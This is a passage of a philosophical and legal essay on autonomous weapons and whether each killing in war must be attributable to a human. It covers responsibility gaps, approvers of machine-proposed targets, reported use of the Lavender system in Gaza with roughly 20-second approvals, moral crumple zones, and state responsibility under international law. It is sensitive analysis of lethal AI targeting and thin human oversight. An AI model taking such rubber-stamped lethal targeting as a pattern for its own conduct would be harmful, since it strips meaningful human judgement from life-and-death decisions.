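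The gambit has stricter conditions than the blank check. The person who takes it must have a real part in making or using the weapon, and a good understanding of both the technology and the place where it will operate. Her army should help by buying software whose workings people can follow directly and by keeping records of how the makers developed it. Nobody can order her to take the gambit, and it can't be one of the duties of her job. The praise and blame she accepts are judgments of her own moral character, not of her as the holder of an office.

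Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons meant to disable equipment, or to stop people without killing or permanently injuring them. With lethal weapons, the person taking the gambit would be gambling with other people's lives. The laws of war protect civilians from attack, and Taddeo and Blanchard argue that soldiers who give up their own protection do so on the assumption that the enemy will kill them intentionally, not through a gamble that went wrong. The patrol's commander therefore couldn't take the gambit. An artillery officer also takes a risk with every shell she fires, but she knows roughly how widely her shells scatter, just as the patrol's commander knows the error rate behind attack B. The gambit also covers things that no trial has measured, like the fault in attack C.

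Taddeo and Blanchard want the gambit of accepting responsibility in advance to make a person accountable and also to support a judgement of her character, which requires that her conduct express that character. Suppose two officers release identical non-lethal weapons for the same reasons and with the same precautions. One weapon works, and the other blinds a bystander in a way nobody could have predicted. Both officers took the same risk, so if one was reckless, the other was too. The second officer can accept blame for the injury, but that doesn't give her a fault that the first officer lacks.

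They also say that it would be unjustified to hold people responsible for behaviour they didn't intend, and unfair if they lacked the information to prevent it. The officer may remove the unfairness by accepting responsibility, but she still didn't intend the injury. Authorship doesn't depend on accepting responsibility. If an officer announced that she would release the weapon but that nothing it did would be her doing, she would still be the author of what it did, just as a driver would still be the author of what she did with her car if she put a similar notice in its window.

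The gambit excludes the third president because she had no part in making or releasing the robots. But anyone who can use the gambit is already connected to what the weapon does, whether or not she accepts responsibility.

### What an approver needs

An army could instead have a person approve each target that a machine proposes. The strike wouldn't happen without her approval, so she is at least one of its authors, unlike a guarantor. She can also look at one man's file and decide whether to have him killed, whereas the patrol's commander had never heard of the armoured car's driver. Approval could therefore satisfy even a strict version of the attribution requirement, on which a killing must express someone's judgement about the particular person killed.

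Devitt (2022), who writes about soldiers making decisions with AI, holds that a person is morally blameworthy only if she knows the situation, can intervene, and has agency over her decision. The approver must meet similar conditions for a killing to express her judgement.

The approver must have some evidence about the target besides the machine's recommendation, and a rough idea of how often and in what circumstances the machine goes wrong. She needn't understand the software, just as a surgeon can use a scan without knowing how the scanner works. But a surgeon can compare the scan with the patient's symptoms, while an approver who sees only a name and a score has nothing to compare them with.

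She also needs enough time to weigh the evidence, and how much is enough depends on the case. Two seconds may be enough for a gunner who sees a tank turning its gun towards him, but working out from phone records whether a man is a fighter or only a fighter's cousin may take more than two hours. A better test than a fixed minimum time is whether she would have noticed if the evidence had pointed the other way.

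Finally, the officer who approves a target must be able to refuse. If her superiors punish officers who reject targets, her approval may show only that she wants to keep her post. The power to refuse is also of little use without evidence, since she could then only refuse at random.

These conditions are hard to meet even for a conscientious approver. Devitt describes how British naval radar operators missed more and more signals as their watches went on, and decades of later research found that people who monitor a reliable system become complacent. She thinks large language models could make this worse, because their recommendations are worded so clearly and confidently that people stop questioning them.

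A reasonable objection is that people often rely on others without checking. A commander who trusts an experienced scout may order an attack based on his report, and the attack still expresses her judgement, though part of that judgement is about the scout. An approver with good reason to trust a machine likewise judges that it usually picks out the right people. Like the patrol commander's, this is a judgement about a whole class of people, and she could make it once without looking at each target.

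### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. A post from Utrecht University describes Lavender as a decision-support system. It recommends targets, and people authorise and carry out the strikes, so it isn't an autonomous weapon.

Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Longreads (2024) quotes his report that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to check why the machine had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm it was a man. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify these unnamed sources' claims, the army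 allegedly knew that Lavender was right only about 90% of the time. The Conversation adds that another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked man went home, often to his family.

Officers also spoke to the *Guardian*, and one said that commanders had shouted at them to bring more targets, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. They said that before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off.

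The Israeli army (IDF) rejected these claims in its response to the *Guardian*. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that its procedures require assessing the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

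However, the army had already said that it used AI to select many of its targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the army's claim that a system called the Gospel helped it identify enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. This is hard to reconcile with the denial, unless the Gospel picks out buildings and equipment and finds combatants only indirectly.

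Otherwise, both accounts could be largely true, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible, and asks whether anyone analyses the machine's results before passing them to the people who handle the strike.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 were mistakes, and an officer who checked only the target's sex would catch only the women among them. So if the officers' account is right, an officer who approved a target judged that the target was a man and that Lavender was reliable enough. The killing was still partly attributable to the officer, but the decision to accept one error in ten belonged mainly to whoever gave the sweeping approval. If analysts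 did what the army says its directives require, they reached their own conclusions about each person, and the killings could express those conclusions.

One officer told the *Guardian* that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, then said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The machine's lack of any wish for revenge could count in its favour, but people approved the strikes, so they can't disown the killings by saying that the machine did it.

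Nearly nine months into the war, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argued that outsiders couldn't fully check the claims without access to the army's systems, but that the evidence suggested the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, giving analysts more time would not have been enough, because comparing a recommendation with the same faulty data isn't an independent check, even if an analyst spends an hour on it.

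### When blame falls on the nearest operator

An approver may also get more of the blame than she should. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which Porter and colleagues also use, for an operator in this position. Just as part of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots, although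 Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them on other planes.

The pilots flew the plane into the stall, so the crash was partly their doing, but it was a mistake to treat it as theirs alone. Blame doesn't always fall on the operator, however. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, reports blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish points out that by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

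An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could easily become a crumple zone. The log would record her approval of the strike, but not how little she knew. Devitt's military example is the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed 42 people. The military removed people from command, reprimanded them or sent them for retraining, but in Devitt's view nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems that led to the bombing. However, those disciplined included a general, so the blame didn't fall only on the people closest to the strike.

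An advantage of the blank check is that a president who has publicly accepted the blame may draw it away from the officer at the screen. Unlike the officer, the president could have kept the machine out of the war.

But having a named human who can be punished does not satisfy the attribution requirement. Suppose the army in the patrol case appoints an officer to answer for every strike, and she agrees to go to prison if one turns out to be a crime. If the other three still fill in their fields without knowing what the rest have entered, her agreement doesn't make the killing of the armoured car's crew her act or theirs. It would be her act only if she took part in the decision to launch the weapons. If the killing must also express her judgement, she would have to decide for herself that the crew, or people like them, were legitimate targets.

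## Arguments that a killing need not be attributable to anyone

If naming an officer to answer for a killing doesn't make it anyone's act, an army could ask why it has to be anyone's act. Several philosophers defend autonomous machines even where nobody would be responsible for some of the harm the machines do. Most of them mean that nobody would be to blame, so their arguments count more directly against Sparrow's requirement that someone be responsible for each death in war than against a requirement that each killing be attributable to a human.

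### Tolerated errors

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be, given its cost, its usefulness and who would suffer if it failed. Engineers don't build bridges to survive everything, for example. If a bridge collapses after the kind of rain that falls once in 300 years, and making it strong enough to survive would have taken money from better uses, nobody is to blame for the deaths. But the builder is to blame if the bridge collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete.

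With other products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is reliable enough. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand, and one patient, Andy, hallucinates. His case alone doesn't show whether the drug meets that standard. If it does, the company isn't to blame for his hallucinations, because it did what morality required. But Simpson and Müller think the company is still responsible for them, because it knowingly sold something that could cause serious harm. They also think it may owe Andy compensation.

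They then apply this to weapons, which might have a tolerance level of, say, one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is to blame for a weapon's mistakes if the weapon is as reliable as morality requires and everyone uses it within its limits.
2. Morality doesn't require a weapon to be perfect if it puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and at as little risk as the technology allows.
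3. Some autonomous weapons will meet both conditions.
4. So a weapon can be morally acceptable, as far as responsibility and risk are concerned, even though nobody is to blame for some of the civilians it kills.

The second premise needs a defence, because a policy can reduce the number of deaths and still be unfair. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, so about 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Only about 11 die, but that million face five times their original risk for the benefit of the rest.

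Autonomous weapons can look like the second policy, since an army protects its own soldiers by exposing foreign civilians to malfunctions. Simpson and Müller reply that those civilians were already in danger from human soldiers. If the weapons kill fewer of them, the change is more like removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the other half, which makes everyone safer, though not equally. Similarly, people who live below a new dam face a new risk that it will burst, but they may be much less likely to drown than before.

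This reply depends on what the army would have done without the machines. If it would have sent pilots over the same area, the farmer in attack B may well be safer with the patrol. If it would have left the area alone because it couldn't spare any pilots, the patrol exposes him to a new danger. Simpson and Müller treat the worry that such weapons will make war more likely as a separate objection, but it seems to bear on their comparison too.

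Simpson and Müller's argument is about accountability, and it may even presuppose authorship. They rely on the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes the one worker's right not to be killed, but doesn't violate it if diverting the trolley was permissible. Simpson and Müller say that a tolerated killing of a civilian likewise infringes his right without violating it. But only a person can infringe a right. A flood that drowns a farmer doesn't infringe his rights. So if attack B infringed the farmer's right, some person infringed it, and the obvious candidate is the commander.

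A weapon with ends of its own, like the one in attack D, doesn't trouble them much either. They think that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Even when the task itself is harmless, an adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, and so is whoever deploys a weapon that is nearly, but not fully, a moral agent. This is a good answer to Sparrow, but it doesn't satisfy the attribution requirement, because negligence can make the adult responsible for a crash even though the learner was driving.

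The argument does not cover Attack A, the lawful strike, because Simpson and Müller assume that combatants have no complaint about being killed. A defender of the requirement can therefore accept everything they say about risk, but she still has to explain what complaint the armoured car's crew could have.

### Burri on machine decisions

Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, argues against the idea that a targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a machine made it. She accepts that autonomous weapons raise important problems and doesn't want that idea to distract people from them. Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, quotes her answers to four objections and criticises most of them, although he favours the weapons more than she does.

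One objection is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. Arandjelović quotes Burri's reply that the weapons needn't be sophisticated moral thinkers, as long as a conscientious officer sends them only where they can recognise conditions under which killing is permissible. That is a fair description of attack A, but it leaves a human making the moral judgement, so it doesn't support allowing killings that are attributable to no one.

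Burri gives the example of a programmer who hides that his software is unpredictable. She thinks he is reckless and remains responsible for any unforeseeable harm it does. Arandjelović rightly objects that this programmer could foresee the danger, even if the officer who used the weapon could not. The programmer's case resembles that of the test officer in C2, who deleted the record of a fault, and it doesn't help with C, where nobody knew.

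Another objection is that killing by machine is heartless. Burri grants that when a soldier on the just side faces very little risk, the best way for him to kill an unjust enemy is with empathy, for the right reasons, and in a way that "feels the weight of the decision". But she thinks armies should still remove even a small risk to their soldiers if they can. Her case for the weapons shares Strawser's premise about unnecessary risk to soldiers, and she adds that machines could protect them from emotional as well as physical harm.

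Burri's answers are about accountability and expression. Her concession somewhat helps a defender of the requirement, since it implies that attack A lacked something good that a gunner might have supplied. But it makes a human's empathy an ideal rather than a requirement, and an army can reasonably give up an ideal to save a soldier's life.

Arandjelović doesn't accept attributability even as an ideal. He argues that compassion for soldiers counts in favour of letting machines kill, because killing traumatises people, and notes that countries with the death penalty try to distance executioners from the deaths they cause. That distance may spare executioners distress, but they have still killed the prisoner.

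### What is bad about a gap?

In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs challenged people who worry about responsibility gaps to explain what is bad about such gaps. Champagne's critical reply, *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), reports that Königs accepts that gaps may arise, but only where nobody was careless or malicious. If a manufacturer, programmer or operator was negligent, that person is to blame, however autonomous the machine was. People therefore still have a reason to prevent harm, and "we need not be too concerned about" the gaps that remain.

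A case from the Iraq war, discussed in Schieman's *The Soldier's Share*, supports the premise about negligence. Steven Green, an American soldier, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him on duty, more or less independently of how much blame Green himself deserved. If so, officers who field a weapon they should know is unfit can be guilty even if the machine is not. Schieman expects such weapons to require more foresight from commanders, which would leave more people to blame.

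Champagne, who devised the "blank check" with Tonkens, objects that Königs's position doesn't make sense. He thinks a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as something that bothers nobody can't be a calamity. Königs had already answered that if the term means this, there are no responsibility gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but it changes only the label. In attack C, surrendered soldiers are dead and nobody is to blame, and we still need to know whether having nobody to blame makes their deaths worse.

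Champagne's other objection concerns machines that really decide for themselves. He compares them to the cartoon bullets in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, little cowboys who choose where to fly. It would be hard to blame a police officer for where such a bullet went. But one could still blame the officer for loading it, and Champagne says that we can refuse to release such robots or make people answer for releasing them. This is close to what Königs says about carelessness.

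The comparison does show a difference between the patrol's attacks. Huzeyfe Demirtas, who takes a view like Königs's, compares a malfunctioning weapon to an arrow that a soldier shoots after taking every reasonable precaution. If the arrow kills someone by accident, he thinks the soldier isn't responsible. Champagne replies that an autonomous weapon can do something terrible without malfunctioning. Attacks B and C are like the arrow, and D is like the cartoon bullets.

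Königs directs his argument at accountability. Even if Demirtas is right that the archer isn't responsible for the death, the archer has killed someone. Still, a defender of the attribution requirement will find it harder than Sparrow does to say what is bad about a gap. Sparrow can answer that soldiers will commit more war crimes if nobody can be punished for them, but the defender needs an answer that also covers lawful killings, where there is no crime to deter.

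She can more easily answer Daniel Tigard's reason for denying that there are gaps. As Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that if neither the machine nor any human can fittingly be held responsible, the demand that someone be responsible is misplaced. This seems right about a demand made after the killing, but the attribution requirement is a condition that must be met before killing is permitted. Similarly, if every prescription must have a doctor's signature, a pharmacist given an unsigned one must not hand over the drug.

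The answer also depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the gap as a set of problems. As Danaher lists them, there may be no one to blame, no one who is morally accountable, no one who is publicly accountable, or no one who takes active responsibility beforehand. Attack C leaves nobody to blame, but the commander can still report publicly on what happened. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Judging by their names, these concern knowledge and control, and a careful driver can kill a child while lacking both the relevant knowledge and the relevant control.

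Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that the dispute partly repeats an older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment, matter to responsibility. That helps explain why Königs's view seems obvious to some people and outrageous to others. If being responsible just means being a proper target of resentment, no question about responsibility remains once we know that nobody was at fault. Someone who cares about authorship will still want to know whose act the killing was.

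### Sparing people a tragic choice

Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His first premise is that many moral choices are tragic, meaning that every option leaves some obligation unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may have good reason to save the younger one, but her duty to the older one doesn't disappear when she does.

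His second premise is that people have three ways of coping, all of which have drawbacks. They can pretend that there is no conflict, pass the decision to someone else, or decide for themselves and live with the guilt. Passing the decision on may only move the suffering to someone else. For example, Facebook pays moderators to look at the worst of what people post so that its users don't have to, and the work can be traumatic.

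The third premise is that a machine can make the decision without suffering. But this spares people only if nobody then insists on tracing responsibility back to a human. So Danaher concludes that we should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open. He restricts this to choices that really are tragic and to machines we have good reason to trust.

His main examples come from medicine and public administration, but war has similar choices. Suppose the armoured car has stopped beside a farmhouse with a family inside. A strike may kill the family, but holding fire may let the crew kill soldiers at the front. A weapon more sophisticated than the patrol's could make the decision, so the commander would never have to wonder whether she had chosen rightly.

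The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate. In Danaher's version of one of Di Nucci's examples, hospital managers let a machine divide the budget, and they seem just as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that delegation puts some distance between the managers and the outcome, much as two farmers don't decide how to divide a disputed field if they leave the decision to an arbitrator. He adds that the managers shouldn't have been held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice even if they had made it themselves.

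The arbitrator is an awkward example, because a person still divided the field. The other answer weakens the case for machines, because if managers who do their best with an impossible choice deserve no blame, they don't need a machine to protect them from it. Danaher could say that people will blame them anyway, and he hopes that machines will help people stop doing this. But that would be a use for machines in a society that blames people unfairly, and such a society could also try to blame people more fairly.

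This argument comes closest to rejecting attributability itself. Danaher wants people to stop regarding certain choices as theirs, and he would sometimes prefer a system that hides how it weighs competing values. If a weapon with such a system struck the car beside the farmhouse, the commander couldn't explain why the danger to the family had been worth it. The strike would express her decision to trust the machine, but nobody's judgement about the family. Whether she killed them is a separate question, and distance alone doesn't settle it.

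A defender of the attributability requirement can accept that tragic choices leave obligations behind and ask who owes them. The surviving family might reasonably want an explanation and an apology as well as money. Danaher proposes social insurance funds for unexpected harms. A fund could compensate the family, but it could not explain the strike or apologise for it, because it did not carry out the strike.

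The commander's distress is still a harm, and a defender shouldn't ignore it. But we can relieve people of blame without denying that they acted. When we comfort Williams's lorry driver, for example, we tell him that the accident wasn't his fault, but we don't deny that he was driving.

### What an unattributed death could be worth

Someone who thinks every killing must be attributable to a human may concede that autonomous weapons would save lives but say that attribution matters more. In an invented example, human forces would win a battle by killing 100 enemy combatants lawfully and 10 civilians by mistake, while autonomous weapons would win it by killing 100 combatants and 6 civilians. She would have to prefer the human forces, even though they would kill four more civilians.

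Let *w* be the extra wrong of a death that isn't attributable to a human, measured in deaths, so that *w* = 0.5 would make such a death 1.5 times as bad as an attributable one. Let *U* be the number of unattributable deaths. The machines save 10 − 6 = 4 lives but add a wrong of *w* × *U*, which outweighs the lives saved when *w* is greater than 4/*U*.

| Deaths that the machines leave unattributed | *U* | *w* must exceed |
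|---|---|---|
| None, because the commander is the author of them all | 0 | There is nothing to weigh |
| One civilian | 1 | 4 |
| All 6 civilians | 6 | 0.67 |
| The 6 civilians and the 100 combatants | 106 | 0.04 |

If the requirement covers only the civilians, the case against the machines succeeds only if the lack of an author is about two-thirds as bad as the death itself, which is a strong claim. If it also covers the combatants, about 4% as bad is enough. Both forces kill the combatants, so those deaths don't affect the number of lives saved, but each one adds another *w* to the case against the machines. With 1,000 combatants, *w* would only have to exceed 0.004.

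Extending the requirement to lawful killings makes it much stronger but also harder to justify. An opponent can accept that being killed by a machine is in some way slightly worse and still deny that this was true of attack A, where the crew were legitimate targets.

The sum also assumes that every killing by the human forces is attributable. That is doubtful on the thick reading, expression, because honest mistakes may not count as attributable. If none of the human forces' 10 mistaken killings is attributable, and the machines' only unattributable killings are their 6 mistaken ones, the machines make fewer mistakes and also leave fewer killings unattributable. On the thin reading, authorship, the commander of weapons like the patrol's is arguably the author of every death, so requiring attributability no longer conflicts with saving lives.

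Burri's concern for soldiers changes the calculation again. If the human forces would also lose 20 of their own people, the machines save 24 lives, and *w* must exceed 4 if only civilians count, or about 0.23 if combatants count too.

One might try to find *w* by asking people what risks they would accept. In a village of 1,000, someone who is indifferent between a 10 in 1,000 chance of being killed by soldiers and a 6 in 1,000 chance of being killed by machines has set *w* at 0.67. Simpson and Müller think some people might have such preferences, and compare these people to shoppers who would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes tax. But they expect the aversion to fade as robots become familiar, as it did with self-checkout machines. If it does, a defender of the attributability requirement will have to say that the wrong never depended on what people dislike.

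### Refusing to weigh

Suppose *w* is 0.05. With 106 unattributed deaths, the added wrong is equivalent to 5.3 deaths, which is more than the 4 lives saved. A defender who relies on this sum would let four more civilians die to spare 106 other people a much smaller wrong. Those four could object that nobody else has nearly as much at stake.

Simpson and Müller think just war theory supports a protest of this kind, because the theory doesn't let total welfare decide what may be done to individuals. If we compare people's claims one at a time, a whole life counts for more than a twentieth of a life, however many people have the smaller claim. A defender who compares claims this way loses the advantage she gained by counting the combatants.

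A defender of the attribution requirement might instead refuse to weigh it against other considerations. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs, even though fewer people would die. On their view, the ban on killing the patient isn't just another consideration to weigh. If the attribution requirement is the same kind of rule, an army must win without unattributable killings or not fight.

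But the surgeon who obeys the rule lets five people die, whereas the army in the example kills civilians whichever forces it sends, and kills four more if it obeys the attribution requirement by sending soldiers. A defender of the requirement therefore can't rely on the idea that killing is worse than letting die. She needs to show that an unattributed killing is wrong in a way that a soldier's mistaken killing isn't, and that preventing mistaken killings, however many, can't justify it.

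An easier way to reject the sum is to deny that *w* has a value. Danaher points out that if moral values are plural, there may be no common scale for comparing them, and the others still matter when we choose one. A defender could say this about attribution and human life, and it would be a good reason not to trust a figure like 0.04. It would be an equally good reason not to say that attribution must always outweigh life.

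An absolute requirement also has to hold when the difference in civilian deaths is enormous. Suppose that human forces would kill 10,000 civilians and the machines still only 6. *w* would have to exceed 94 to outweigh the lives saved, even with all the combatants included, which means that a killing not attributable to a human would be about 95 times as bad as one that is. An absolutist needn't accept this figure, because she doesn't weigh attributability against lives, but she does have to tell the army to send the soldiers, and very few people would agree with her.

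Another possible reason for doubt comes from the abstract of *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, where Leveringhaus says that the loss of human agency points to a wider problem about the role of moral rights in just war theory. If the crew in attack A have no *right* to a human killer, the patrol may lose something valuable without wronging them. Many people think that even rights can give way in an emergency, so it is hard to see why the requirement to avoid such a loss should be absolute.

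A defender of the attribution requirement can, like Purves and colleagues, claim only a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh. The requirement would still forbid armies to use unattributable killing merely because it was cheaper or slightly safer, but it would give way when many lives depended on such killing. Thomson's distinction would then apply to the requirement itself. An army that broke it to save thousands of civilians would have acted permissibly, but it might still owe the relatives of the dead an explanation of why it chose to kill in a way that nobody could call their own act.

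## How international law attributes a killing without punishing anyone

If a killing was not a crime, there is nobody to try, so relatives who want an explanation can't get one from a criminal trial. But under international law a killing can count as a state's act, and the state can owe something for it, even if no soldier did anything a court would punish.

### Whose act, which breach, what reparation

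In 2001 the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that lawyers widely regard these articles as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and it then owes reparation.

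International law treats what a state organ does in its official role as the state's own act, and an army is a state organ. So when the patrol's commander releases the weapons, her state has released them, even if she was disobeying orders. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a state at war is also responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta explains in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024) that some lawyers think this covers even what soldiers do as private individuals, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting officially or privately.

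Attribution is separate from lawfulness. Attack A, the strike on the armoured car, is attributable to the state but breaches no international obligation, so the state owes no reparation for it.

A state that breaches international law must end the breach and repair the harm. It may have to restore what it took, pay compensation, or give "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or a formal apology. None of this is punishment. Intent to harm generally doesn't matter, unless the rule the state broke requires it.

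The right to claim reparation usually belongs to another state rather than to the victims. If the farmer in attack B was a citizen of the enemy country, his government could demand reparation, but his family ordinarily couldn't. States often pay without accepting that they broke the law. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Pacholska points out that even when a violation is obvious, states pay without admitting liability, so a payment is little evidence of whether an attack was lawful.

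### Gaeta on who acts when the weapon strikes

The lawyer Bérénice Boutin argues, as Gaeta reports, that a state is responsible for a breach only if some human conduct caused it. When an operator can override a weapon, Boutin finds that cause in the decisions of the leaders who authorised the weapon and set its limits. When nobody can override the weapon once it is active, she thinks the link to any human is too weak. She proposes treating such a weapon as if it operated under the state's direction and control, much as the law treats a private group that a state directs.

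Gaeta replies that if the leaders' decision is a close enough cause in one case, it is hard to see why it isn't in the other. But her main objection is that attribution doesn't depend on causes. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist whose reports shaped the ILC's rules, called attribution a "normative" operation, meaning that an act is the state's because a legal rule makes it so. A state can act only through people who carry out its functions. Once its soldiers attack with a weapon, what the weapon does in that attack is part of the state's act, however independently the software selected the target. Otherwise, Gaeta warns, states could escape responsibility for unlawful attacks by blaming software that nobody can explain.

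She makes a similar argument about criminal law. The relevant war crimes consist of directing or launching an attack in certain circumstances, for example when its targets are civilians. The user of the weapon launches the attack, even if an algorithm selects the target. A malfunction may affect what we can say the user knew or intended, but the user still launched the attack, just as a soldier whose shell goes astray still launched one.

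This only partly supports the moral case for attributing the patrol's killings to the commander, because Gaeta attributes the attack to her, not each death. The International Criminal Court can convict someone of attacking civilians without proof that anyone died. A philosopher could therefore accept everything Gaeta says about the law and still doubt that the commander killed the soldiers in attack C.

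### When a mistake is a breach

Gaeta thinks a state breaks the ban on attacking civilians even if its soldiers made an honest and reasonable mistake. On her view, killing the farmer in attack B was a breach, so the state owes reparation even though the commander was careful.

Pacholska thinks such mistakes may not be breaches. She cites the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. In 2005 it accepted that Eritrean shells had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

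Her example suggests that this exception may not cover attack B. Villagers fleeing from fighters at night carry machetes for protection and approach a military base, whose defence system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check and authorises the system to fire after they confirm the threat. Pacholska thinks the state has broken no rule if no further precautions were feasible. In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without waiting for confirmation. That is a breach, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. Nobody reviewed the strike on the farmer either, so the state could rely on the exception only if no human could feasibly have reviewed it.

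In attack C, where an unforeseeable fault led to the deaths of surrendered soldiers, the state might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply with the law. Pacholska says that a simple mechanical malfunction usually qualifies, while Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the strict conditions. One condition is that the state did not assume the risk of the event, and a state that releases weapons for two hours with nobody reviewing their strikes has arguably assumed it. Even if the plea succeeded, the attack would still count as the state's act. The plea works like an excuse, and the state might still have to pay compensation.

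### Guilt, command responsibility and immunity

Criminal guilt requires more than having launched the attack. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the attacker knew the targets were civilians, and the commander in attack B did not know this about the farmer. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard to Stanislav Galić, who commanded troops besieging Sarajevo. It required only that the attacker should have been aware that the victims were civilians. The patrol's commander would probably escape conviction even on that standard, since the risk she took is assumed to be reasonable in this example.

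Knowing the error rate could count against her if the rate were much higher. Gaeta suggests that someone who attacks with a weapon that has already struck the wrong targets might be found to have intended the result if it strikes the wrong target again. The weapon in attack C had no such record. In C2, the test officer who hid the fault seems to deserve punishment, but perhaps not for a war crime. Gaeta argues that programmers usually work in peacetime, without the link to a particular armed conflict that a war crime requires, and the same might be true of the test officer.

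A commander can also be liable for failing to control other people. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict her if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Yugoslavia tribunal stressed, in the case of the prison commander Milorad Krnojelac, that the charge concerns the superior's own failure of duty, not the subordinates' crimes. On that understanding, she is accountable for her failure to act, but the killings are still attributable to her soldiers. (The International Criminal Court's statute is harder to read this way, because it describes the commander as responsible for the crimes themselves.)

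Command responsibility doesn't fit the patrol, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. The lawyer Alessandra Spadaro made the point in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. A court could ask whether the commander should have stopped a lieutenant who shot the surrendered soldiers, but attack C involved no lieutenant, and nobody else committed a crime.

Attack A falls under combatant immunity. Soldiers in a state's army have a right to take part in a war between states, so an enemy that captures the commander can hold her until the fighting ends but can't try her for lawful killings. Rebels in a civil war have no such immunity. Their government can try a rebel for murder if he kills a soldier in battle. A soldier who kills a rebel in the same battle has also killed someone, but may have committed no crime. Immunity protects a soldier from punishment for what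 she did, so it would make little sense to claim it for a killing that wasn't her act.

| Attack | Is it the state's act? | Did the state breach the law? | Is the commander criminally liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: enemy crew | Yes | No | No. The attack was lawful, and she has combatant immunity. |
| B: farmer | Yes | Yes for Gaeta. For Pacholska, it depends on whether the army took every feasible precaution. | No, if the risk was reasonable. No subordinate committed a crime. |
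| C: surrendered soldiers | Yes | Yes for Gaeta, unless a plea of *force majeure* succeeds. Pacholska is more willing to accept that plea. | No. She neither knew nor should have known of the fault, and no subordinate committed a crime. |

### What an investigation can tell relatives

Human rights law requires states to investigate deaths that may have violated the right to life. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons.

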